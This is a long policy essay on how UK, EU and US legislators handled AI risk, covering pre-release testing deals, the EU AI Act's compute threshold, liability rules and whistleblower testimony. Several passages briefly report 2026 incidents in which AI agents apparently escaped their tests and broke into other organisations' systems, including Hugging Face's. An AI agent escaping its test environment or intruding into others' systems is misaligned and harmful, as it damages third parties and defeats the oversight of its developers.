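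Clifford rejected the charge of regulatory capture, arguing that the summit put demands on large companies, not small ones, and that anyone building something unusually powerful should face unusual scrutiny. He answered the objection that safety rules are meant to keep out startups, but not the Lords' other worry, that officials might absorb the views of the few companies that understood the technology.

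The question returned in September 2026, when Chi Onwurah, by then the committee's chair, wrote to the AI minister that Clifford's new lobbying post at Anthropic created "a clear conflict of interest" with his continuing role as chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. The committee published the letter as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026). A job he took three years later is weak evidence of his motives in 2023.

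### The promise of access to models

The testing agreement was the summit's most concrete result, but it soon ran into problems. In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early access to their models. In November Clifford told MPs that all nine companies at the summit had agreed to testing before release.

In further, more modest answers, he said officials were still negotiating the detailed contracts with the first three companies. They were asking for access in the form the public would have, not for the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The agreement was not binding. "In theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow," he said.

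In spring 2024 journalists reported that the Institute was struggling to get models before their release. In the final report that May, MPs wrote that the reported problems were, "if accurate, a major concern", because releasing models without the promised tests would undermine the Institute's purpose. They wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access and publish the developer's reasons.

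Unusually, this claim reached a committee report through the press, whereas the witnesses in November had described the agreement as a success. The words "if accurate" suggest that MPs had not been able to confirm the claim, although they could call ministers and officials to answer questions. But Clifford had prepared them for it by admitting that the companies were free to withdraw.

The July 2024 general election then ended the committee. The government's reply, published as the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), appeared on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the report and under a new Labour government. The agreement was aimed at models due in 2024, so by then it was too late to test most of them before release.

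Access had since improved a little. In late 2024 the Institute and its American counterpart published results from pre-release tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. Those tests show that some companies cooperated, but not what happened with the others that spring.

The arrangement remained voluntary. In her September 2026 letter, Onwurah asked the minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face intrusion. That autumn, Parliament heard that the UK had no statutory power to demand access.

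## European Parliament, 2023–26: general-purpose models and liability

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information about the most capable AI models, examine the models themselves and fine their developers. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had pressed for these rules since 2023, but they worked mostly through amendments and closed negotiations, and few outside witnesses appear in the record.

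### The hearings on record

The hearing with the best-known scientists took place on 21 March 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees, which shared responsibility for the AI Act, heard from Stuart Russell, who later testified in Washington and London, and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. According to ALLAI's *Catelijne speaks at European Parliament on AI Act*, the group's president, Catelijne Muller, told members at the same hearing about gaps she saw in the Act, including general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks.

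Later sessions were smaller, and most of them came after the Act had passed:

| Date | Committee | Subject | Speakers from outside the Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2025 | Legal affairs | AI Liability Directive | Not named in the Parliament's summary |
| 4 June 2025 (workshop) | Legal affairs | Generative AI and copyright | The author of a commissioned study and two experts |
| 18 March 2026 | Civil liberties, constitutional affairs, European Democracy Shield | AI and elections | Sofia Calabrese (European Partnership for Democracy), Ines Narciso (CyberPeace Institute), Juliane Müller (International IDEA) |
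| 6 May 2026 | Internal market | Cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's Mythos model | Officials from the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| 14 July 2026 | Internal market | Anthropic's models and European access to them | Donny Greenberg (Anthropic), Lucilla Sioli (the Commission's AI Office) |

The European Parliament lists a dozen events involving its civil liberties committee from June 2025 to March 2026, and only the elections hearing was about AI. The hearing's programme, *Democracy and Elections in the AI Era* (European Parliament, 2026), allotted the three experts 15 minutes in total, followed by an hour of questions.

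That hearing has the clearest link to a later text. Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, who was drafting a report on AI and the EU's institutions, spoke at the start, and the full Parliament adopted the report on 12 November by 405 votes to 133. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) says the report calls for closer scrutiny of AI in democratic processes, which was the subject of the hearing. The report also calls for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security. The constitutional affairs committee had backed an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, but that idea probably didn't come from the hearing's three witnesses, who specialised in elections and disinformation. The resolution does not bind the Commission.

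Anthropic had restricted Mythos in April because of the model's skill at hacking. It declined the committee's invitation to the May session, reportedly because of the short notice, so members made most of the alarming claims themselves. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* quotes the Austrian liberal Anna Stürgkh warning of large-scale cyberattacks on hospitals and banks. Leila Chaibi, of the Left group, thought that developers, including Chinese ones, could produce open models of this kind within six to twelve months.

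The officials were calmer. Sioli, who directs the AI Office, said Mythos had significant capabilities but that other models would soon catch up, because its hacking skill came with improvements in its other abilities. Hans de Vries, of the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, told members that frontier AI was "not security's doomsday", since companies were already using weaker models to find and fix their own security flaws. But LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, reports that the AI Office had not gained access to Mythos in its talks with Anthropic. The office's assessment presumably relied on what Anthropic and outside testers had disclosed.

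Anthropic did attend in July. The committee had asked for Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy, but Anthropic sent Greenberg, a member of its technical staff who had joined in April. SC Media's *European lawmakers criticize Anthropic for AI policy hearing representation* calls this the first hearing of its kind in Brussels on the risks of advanced AI. It also reports that members noticed Greenberg apparently reading out answers and wondered whether an AI system had written them.

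*MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* (White) reports two of his factual claims. He said that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries had used Anthropic's models to look for security flaws and had found more than 10,000 in the first month, and that rivals would have models with similar abilities within months. The first claim is Anthropic's count of its own programme. The second is a forecast, though Sioli had said much the same in May.

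The members drew a conclusion that Greenberg had not argued for, and their response shows how a claim that a model is dangerous can become an argument for building a similar one in Europe. In June the US government had temporarily barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's strongest models, and the Dutch MEP Dirk Gotink said this showed that the transatlantic partnership was less solid than Europeans had expected. The main political groups had already called for investment in European models in a plenary debate on 19 May, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*.

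Members also get information about AI outside hearings. Since October 2024, a joint working group of the internal market and civil liberties committees has followed how the Commission applies the AI Act, and its co-chairs report back to the committees. The group also hears from officials, including the European Data Protection Supervisor, who spoke about enforcement in March 2026. In *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, the campaign group PauseAI quotes Russell telling members in Brussels, "We are on a trajectory towards a loss of control." The commissioned studies matter most for the liability file.

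### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put strict duties on high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants. A model that can write poems, computer code and job rejection letters has no single intended purpose, and the proposal contained no rules for it.

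The Future of Life Institute asked for such rules in a 2021 position paper, about seven months before Tegmark spoke at the hearing. Others thought the Commission had been right to regulate uses. The law professor Hacker (2022) argued that general-purpose models should face the high-risk rules only in specific high-risk uses. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, which Time magazine later obtained, OpenAI similarly wrote that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself.

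The Council acted before Parliament. In December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, it agreed to extend some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the details to a later act.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published the open letter calling for a six-month pause, which Bengio, Russell and Marcus signed. In April a dozen MEPs working on the AI Act replied with their own letter. They disagreed with some of the more alarmist statements but agreed that powerful AI needed serious political attention. They said the Act dealt with specific high-risk uses, and that powerful general-purpose AI also needed preliminary rules.

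In May the two committees approved a text that included such rules. In *Progress on the EU AI Act*, published in the institute's newsletter, Jones (2023) welcomed this as in line with the 2021 position paper. The institute can fairly claim some influence, since the members were answering its letter and announced what they meant to do. But they also said that the public's new access to powerful AI had made them reflect, so ChatGPT might have led them to support the same rules without the letter. The 2022 hearing is less likely to have influenced them, because it took place more than a year before the committee vote.

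The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It covered every "foundation model", a model that developers train on broad data and others adapt for many tasks. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and to test their models with independent experts. The text also required an appropriate level of "corrigibility". In AI safety research, a corrigible system is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. The word is rare in legislation, which suggests that someone familiar with the research helped draft the text, though the drafters could have meant only that errors should be fixable. The final Act does not impose the requirement on general-purpose models.

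Negotiations with the Council nearly failed over these rules. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on foundation models with codes of conduct. Mistral, a promising French developer, and Germany's Aleph Alpha both lobbied against the rules. Mistral's adviser Cédric O had been France's digital minister. The companies' access to ministers is easy to establish, but the governments also had their own industrial policies and might have taken the same position without the lobbying.

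The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after three days of talks.

| Version | Rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | None |
| Council, December 2022 | Some high-risk requirements for systems that could have high-risk uses, with details to follow |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Risk reduction, testing and documentation for all foundation models |
| Deal, December 2023 | Documentation and copyright duties for most models, with testing, risk reduction and incident reporting only for those with "systemic risk" |

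The Parliament had held an expert workshop on generative AI on 7 November, during the talks. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) summary, one panel on AI's social and ethical effects discussed jobs and Europe's industrial development as well as risks. By then the negotiators were settling how many models the rules would cover, and the compromise set that scope using a number that was not in the Parliament's June text.

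### The compute threshold

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, each an addition or multiplication of two numbers.

An AI chip of the kind that developers were buying in 2023, Nvidia's H100, could do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. In a large training run it might manage a third of that, say 3.5 × 10^14. Ten thousand such chips would then reach the threshold in

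10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 3.5 × 10^14) ≈ 2.9 million seconds, or about 33 days.

A training run at the threshold of 10^25 operations would cost about $16 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. A laptop doing a trillion operations a second would need more than 300,000 years to do the same computation. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, with about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about twice the threshold. Biden's executive order had set its main reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

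A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it has very many users, and may change the threshold as technology improves.

The main argument for counting operations is that a developer knows roughly how much computing it has bought before training starts, while nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by the governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, defends compute thresholds on these grounds as a first filter for identifying models that regulators should examine more closely. Altman had told US senators that a compute threshold was the easiest test, but the executive order was a much closer model for the EU's rule.

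Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, objected in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. If algorithms become twice as efficient every year, the rate Amodei gave the Senate, a developer in December 2026 could match a December 2023 model trained with 10^25 operations by using about 1.25 × 10^24, an eighth of the threshold. The new model would fall below the threshold despite being as capable as the models that worried legislators three years earlier. Developers can also get better answers from a model by letting it compute for longer on each question, which the Act doesn't count as training.

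Three days after the deal, President Emmanuel Macron of France made a different complaint, that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. This applied better to the Parliament's June text than to the compromise, since the Commission expected the threshold to cover only GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini at first. The threshold covered more models as computing became cheaper, and Epoch AI had counted over 30 above it by June 2025.

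### The risks the law names

The binding articles define systemic risk broadly, as serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Recital 110 lists specific dangers, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, harmful bias, and disinformation. On loss of control, it refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

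That unusual phrase comes from the declaration that governments signed at the Bletchley summit, five weeks before the deal. Most of the recital's list, including the passage on self-copying models, follows a code of conduct that the G7 governments had published two days before the summit, in places word for word. The recital credits "international approaches" with identifying these risks. This is the strongest textual evidence for the source of any warning in the Act, and it shows that the EU's drafters took the wording from government documents rather than hearing testimony, though scientists such as Russell may have influenced those documents.

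A recital imposes no duty, so developers needed more detail. The Commission provided it in July 2025 by publishing a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

Some of the Act's negotiators thought the drafters had gone too far in this direction. In March 2025 seven MEPs who had been rapporteurs or shadow rapporteurs wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, about a late draft. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports their alarm that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". The Lords committee in London had made a similar complaint a year earlier, that attention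 to extreme dangers was crowding out others, but these MEPs had written extreme dangers into the law themselves.

The Commission began using its new powers quickly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that the Commission asked developers about their safety practices about three weeks after 2 August. By October its AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One difficulty is that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and these agents had escaped during tests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal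 proceedings could open in December 2026, with fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

### Can victims prove fault?

Fines do not compensate victims. To get compensation, a victim generally has to sue under national law, and in a fault-based claim must prove fault, damage, and a causal link between them.

In its impact assessment for new liability rules, the European Commission (2022) argued that AI's specific characteristics make the burden of proof hard to meet. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which patients to see first. It ranks a man with a stroke as low priority, and the delay leaves him disabled. He can prove the disability, but he cannot see how the system produced the ranking, and the fault might lie with the developer, the company that adapted the system or the hospital.

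The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, offered claimants two kinds of help. A court could order companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. And if a claimant showed that the developer had breached a relevant duty, such as a testing requirement, and that this had probably affected the system's output, the court would presume that the fault had caused the output unless the developer proved otherwise. The claimant would still have to prove the fault. The Commission also thought the directive would help business, citing a 2020 survey in which 43% of companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an obstacle.

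The Parliament had wanted stricter rules than those in the AI Liability Directive. In 2020 it adopted a resolution by the German conservative Axel Voss asking for strict liability for operators of high-risk systems, under which victims need not prove fault. Voss later became rapporteur for the directive. Work on it stopped during negotiations on the AI Act and resumed in 2024, when the legal affairs committee asked for a further impact assessment.

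Hacker, the law professor who in 2022 had wanted the high-risk rules to apply to general-purpose models only in high-risk uses, wrote the assessment (Hacker 2024). He proposed extending the directive to general-purpose AI and other "high-impact" systems, and combining fault-based with strict liability. He thought the Commission had examined too few alternatives and had not fully analysed the costs and benefits, particularly of strict liability. He also suggested turning the directive into a regulation on all software, which would apply identically in every member state.

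The committee heard the assessment on 30 January 2025. Part of it concerned the EU's other liability law, the revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even without proof of fault. Euronews (2025) reports a concern in the study that large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude might fall outside the directive. The directive covers software but does not treat information as a product, so it is debatable whether it applies when a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice.

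Two days earlier, members of the internal market committee had questioned whether there was a problem to solve. A Liberal member called the directive "profoundly unnecessary" and said many stakeholders she had met knew of no case that current law failed to cover. Voss replied that the EU had 27 different liability laws and that combining them would not burden companies, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*.

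Her argument deserves weight, because legislators should be able to point to someone whom a new law would help. But if proving fault is too difficult or expensive, victims will not sue, and their cases will never become known. One would therefore expect an absence of cases whether existing law works or fails badly. A survey of lawyers who had turned away clients with AI claims would have been better evidence for either side.

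### The Commission drops the directive

On 11 February 2025, less than two weeks after the hearing, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, citing the lack of foreseeable agreement. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI liability directive from consideration* sets the decision alongside a work programme meant to reduce administrative burdens and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's promise in Paris to make things easier for AI companies. The withdrawal seems unlikely to have been a response to the hearing's evidence, which pointed towards a wider directive.

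The Parliament was divided over the directive's withdrawal. Kosma Złotowski, the Polish conservative drafting the internal market committee's opinion, welcomed it, and in May the committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. Voss, whose centre-right group was broadly sceptical of new rules, joined the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei in a letter asking the Commission to bring back an updated version.

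The legal affairs committee's second study, Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), came out in July, five months after the announcement. It recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim, who would then not need to work out which company had made the mistake. According to CADE's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules*, Bertolini considered existing law, including the revised product rules, inadequate for such complex, opaque and autonomous systems.

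The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. On 3 December the legal affairs committee voted against suing the Commission over the withdrawal (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*). The committee had commissioned two studies that recommended stronger rules than the Commission had proposed.

Voss's warning about fragmentation has partly come true. Italy's government has drafted a decree with much the same tools as the abandoned directive. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that it would let courts order disclosure of evidence and give victims a presumption of causality. A person in Milan could therefore have rights that a person in Vienna lacks for the same harm by the same company.

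The incidents with AI agents in 2026 revived the argument. Uuk noted that neither European businesses nor individuals were fully protected when companies' experiments went wrong. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, compensates only natural persons, so it would not help a company whose servers an agent had broken into. Benifei, one of the AI Act's lead negotiators, argued that the Act's fines could not fill the gap and that fault and causation were especially hard to prove when systems made decisions on their own.

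That is a stronger case for strict liability than the hospital example. A court can ask whether a hospital tested its software properly. But if an agent escapes a test in a way nobody foresaw, its developer may have taken every precaution usual at the time, and a fault-based rule would leave the victim to pay. The 2022 directive would not have solved this problem, because it still required proof of fault.

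### What the AI Omnibus changed

In November 2025, while the Parliament was still arguing about liability, the Commission proposed loosening the AI Act through the AI Omnibus, part of a wider package to simplify EU law. The Omnibus mainly delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026.

The case for delay was largely practical. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready, so companies did not know how to meet their duties. Arba Kokalari, the Swedish centre-right MEP who led the file for the internal market committee, also made an argument about competitiveness. In the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, she asked the EU not to "punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products".

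The main objection was that a delay would leave people exposed to systems that the EU had already judged risky, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores people for credit or helps police assess suspects. AI in industrial products divided Germany's government. Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted lighter rules, while lawmakers from his coalition partner, the Social Democrats, wrote to German MEPs asking them to oppose the change, as CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules* reports.

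The Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Talks with the Council broke off in late April after 12 hours, and for a while companies had to prepare for the old deadline in case the new law came too late. The Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

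The deadline for high-risk uses such as recruitment is now 2 December 2027, and for AI inside regulated products such as machinery it is 2 August 2028. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* (2026) had reported that negotiators agreed on these dates before the talks stalled. The law also tightened one rule by banning AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. Michael McNamara, the Irish liberal who led the file for the civil liberties committee, said citizens expected the ban.

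The Omnibus did not delay the rules for models with systemic risk. The Portuguese law firm Morais Leitão (2026) lists stronger powers for the AI Office among its changes. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, which protect against the harms that British committees had told ministers to put first, while the EU's rules on weapons, hacking and loss of control took effect on time. Risk was probably not the main reason for this difference. The rules for general-purpose models apply to a few large developers, most of them American, while the high-risk rules apply to thousands of European companies that had asked their governments for more time.

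### The plenary debate of 22 October 2026

On 22 October the full Parliament debated global rules for AI. Members broadly supported international cooperation, including with China, and several compared AI's risks to those of nuclear weapons. Soares (2026) covered the debate for Tech Policy Press in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, asked for "a strategic AI restraint treaty" like past arms control agreements. Voss, a German conservative, wanted an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with compulsory testing before release, incident reporting and liability. His proposal combined most of the remedies that Altman, Marcus and Russell had asked US senators for in 2023, and by 2026 he could make it without sounding radical.

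Members took their evidence from outside the Parliament. Alexandra Geese, another German Green, cited a 2024 open letter in which former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees warned that financial incentives lead companies to avoid oversight. She also said that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", referring to an essay in which Amodei had called for slower development that September. Von der Leyen had repeated his warning in her State of the Union speech. An AI executive's claim had therefore reached the head of the Commission and then the plenary from his website, without going through a committee, and Geese used it to argue against leaving the rules to companies like his.

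Kokalari objected that Europe's own AI companies were already losing ground, and said that the Greens and Socialists, who wanted more rules, were living on a different planet. She said the AI Act was already a full rulebook and parts of it had yet to take effect. Lagodinsky responded by citing reports of agents escaping their tests. Kokalari's point about the pending rules has some merit, but these were the high-risk rules, which her own file had postponed and which were not written with escaping agents in mind.

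The sharpest dispute was over liability. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the directive "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and asked why AI companies should be treated differently from its manufacturer. She wanted a new law that also covered development and testing, which would reach cases the AI Act may miss. According to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026), Altman had suggested liability for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

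Jozef Síkela, answering for the Commission, said it had supported the directive, but national governments had shown "a big reluctance" to take it forward and no agreement was in sight. He pointed to the AI Act and the revised product liability rules as partial coverage. His account puts the blame on the Council, whose working parties meet in private, though the internal market committee had also asked for the proposal's rejection. None of the speakers who wanted the directive back could introduce it themselves, because only the Commission can normally propose EU laws.

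## US Senate, September 2024: former employees testify

The open letter from AI company employees that Alexandra Geese cited to the European Parliament was already in the US Senate's records. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer who had signed it, attached it to his written testimony for a hearing on 17 September 2024. Blumenthal's subcommittee titled the hearing "Insiders' Perspectives" and heard four people, under oath, about companies they had left:

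| Witness | Position inside | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Member of OpenAI's board from 2021 | November 2023 |
| William Saunders | Safety researcher at OpenAI for three years | February 2024 |
| David Evan Harris | Worked on elections and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta from 2018 | 2023 |
| Margaret Mitchell | Founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team | February 2021 |

Blumenthal said that all four had left because of concerns about their companies' commitment to safety. That describes Saunders well, but Toner gave up her board seat when Altman returned as chief executive, days after she and other directors had dismissed him. Google dismissed Mitchell, citing breaches of its conduct rules, after a public dispute over her team's research. Witnesses with a grievance can still be right, and Hawley pointed out that the executives who had testified earlier always seemed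 to have a large financial interest in what they said.

### How soon companies expected human-level AI

In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) wrote that scientists at AI companies considered artificial general intelligence a serious goal, though outsiders often dismissed it as science fiction or marketing. Many of the scientists thought they could reach it in 10 or 20 years, and some in one to three. Toner was well placed to know what they believed, but she did not say how many held the shortest estimate. She gave no forecast of her own and wrote that she did not know how long people had to prepare.

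Blumenthal had already repeated the claim in his opening remarks, saying that "one to three years has been the latest prediction." Toner had attributed that estimate only to some insiders. Blumenthal had treated Amodei's forecast about biological weapons in much the same way a year earlier.

Saunders thought it plausible that a company could build, in as little as three years, a system that could act on its own for long periods and do most human jobs. At the end of the hearing he put the chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10% or more, and said many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms.

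Saunders's main evidence was o1, a model OpenAI had announced days before. He said OpenAI's systems had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming contest to winning a gold medal. But according to OpenAI's announcement, the model reached a gold-medal score when allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, and finished around the middle of the field under the contestants' limit of 50. Saunders had left OpenAI seven months before the announcement, so he had no inside knowledge of this result.

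The other two witnesses would not give a date. Mitchell said she did not know what human-level intelligence meant for an AI system, and suggested building systems for specific tasks, which are easier to test. Harris thought the date might not matter to senators. Researchers he had met at Russell's conferences feared human extinction, but they wanted the same policies he wanted against deepfakes and bias: liability, licensing, registration and labels on AI-generated content. They may have agreed less than this suggests, because licensing the most capable models would do little about a biased program that screens job applicants.

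The three years Saunders gave end in September 2027. By December 2026 AI systems could act on their own for long periods, as he had described, but they could not yet do most human jobs. The shortest estimate Toner reported, one year, was wrong. Nobody can judge the estimates of 10 or 20 years until at least 2034.

One of the dangers Saunders listed, autonomous cyberattacks, came sooner, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, where Mitchell worked at the time of the hearing. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models by late September 2026. No catastrophe followed, and a forecast of 10% is compatible with either outcome. But these events make it hard to argue that the short timelines estimated in 2024 were only marketing.

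### How OpenAI guarded and tested its models

Saunders's most specific claim, in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), was that for long periods, security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. An executive would have had little reason to volunteer this, and an academic could not have known it. Saunders gave no dates and did not say that anyone had stolen a model. No senator asked whether he had reported the flaws or whether OpenAI had fixed them.

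He also told Blumenthal that OpenAI cared about "maintaining research velocity" and was reluctant to adopt security measures that slowed researchers down. He said the company would often tell customers a release date before working out how much safety testing would fit.

Toner wrote that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, she gave two examples from public reporting. Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. And OpenAI staff had complained about rushed safety work before the company launched a voice assistant in 2024, after Toner had left. She may have known more about the first case than she could say, because she was a director at the time.

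Hawley then read out Altman's May 2023 testimony that OpenAI "conducts extensive testing" before releasing any new system and brings in outside experts, and asked Toner whether it was accurate. She said one could accurately describe the company that way, but that the question was how much testing was enough and who decided. She said she had serious concerns if OpenAI's most aggressive predictions about its own progress were right. So Altman had not misled the senators on this point, but they had learned little from his statement about whether the testing was adequate.

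OpenAI does not seem to have answered the testimony point by point, and no one from the company was at the hearing to reply. The day before the hearing, it announced that its board's safety committee would become an independent body with the power to delay releases. Saunders told senators that OpenAI would say it was improving, but that he doubted it would be ready in time. Two years later, as Lau and colleagues note, The New York Times reported that staff had warned OpenAI's executives about poor supervision of model tests, and that the executives had set those warnings aside to avoid delaying releases. That report fits what Saunders said about release dates but does not confirm the security flaws.

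Mitchell described a similar incentive in *Written Testimony* (2024), explaining that promotions and raises at Google rewarded people for launching things. She and her colleagues designed "model cards", short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups, partly because they could launch a document. Harris recalled an acquaintance who avoided Facebook's election-integrity team because its greatest success was that nothing happened. Agreement among witnesses from three companies makes the claim about incentives more credible, but a subcommittee looking for critics could probably find them at any large company.

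### Harms that had already happened

The claims about present harm had the most published evidence and depended least on inside knowledge. Harris attached press articles and campaign groups' reports to *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (2024), on subjects such as apps that generate fake nude images and the shrinking of safety teams at social media companies. He could confirm some of that shrinking himself, since neither of the Meta teams he had worked on still existed.

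Mitchell gave an early example from her own research, in which she tested an image-describing system in 2015 on photographs of an oil depot explosion that had wounded dozens of people. The system generated a comment about how great the scene looked, because most of its training data was cheerful.

Blumenthal cited a survey by Thorn, a group that fights child exploitation, in which one in ten young people said that friends or classmates had used AI to make sexual images of other children. Moments later, according to the Tech Policy Press transcript, he described the result as one in ten saying that they would do this themselves. Those two shares could differ widely, because a whole class may know about one boy who did it.

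On the same subject, Harris criticised Hugging Face, which employed another witness, Mitchell. Researchers at Stanford had found child abuse images in the data behind Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. Harris testified that one company had removed the model from Hugging Face's site after he asked about it for an article, though he was not sure that his question was the reason, and that Hugging Face still hosted other versions. Mitchell, who was testifying in a personal capacity, said she had not known this. A senator's staff could have checked online that afternoon whether the other versions were still there, but could not have checked the security flaws at OpenAI that way.

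### What a former employee can add

Former employees can describe how a company makes decisions, such as who gets overruled and what happens to safety work when a launch date is close. Executives know this too but have reasons to present it favourably, while academics can speak freely but mostly see the finished product. Toner said people in several companies had told her they wanted outside rules to point to when they argued for slowing down, which an executive would be unlikely to report to the Senate.

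Former employees' inside knowledge soon becomes dated. Mitchell had left Google more than three years earlier, before the ChatGPT boom. Saunders could describe OpenAI's security only up to February 2024, and by September the company could have fixed the flaws he described.

Former employees may also not be free to speak. Toner told Hawley she would answer only as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed. Saunders said OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed, and that they would lose their equity if they refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million by refusing. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Senators therefore heard from the people most willing to accept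 that risk, who may also have been the most worried.

The witnesses also produced no internal documents, such as emails, test results or security audits, for the senators to check. Committees can demand such records from a company, but nobody at the hearing proposed doing so.

Some of the testimony did not depend on inside knowledge of OpenAI. Hawley asked Toner about an argument he had heard from many earlier witnesses, that Congress should do little because of competition with China. She called it an "all-purpose excuse" and said that China regulated its own AI companies heavily and was struggling to get advanced chips. She based this on her research at Georgetown.

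### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. Toner explained that these laws fail in AI because few rules exist, so a dangerous practice may break none of them. Saunders asked for protection whenever an employee suspected a harm or risk to society, and for a clear place to report it.

On 15 May 2025 Republican Senator Chuck Grassley, who by then chaired the Judiciary Committee, introduced a bill that included part of what Saunders wanted. Its original cosponsors were Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz and Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, backed a House version.

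The U.S. Congress's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would forbid employers to punish current or former workers, including contractors, for reporting an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". Violations include breaking federal law and failing to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced AI system. Workers would be protected as long as they reasonably believed they were reporting such a problem.

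A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and employers could not force workers into arbitration first.

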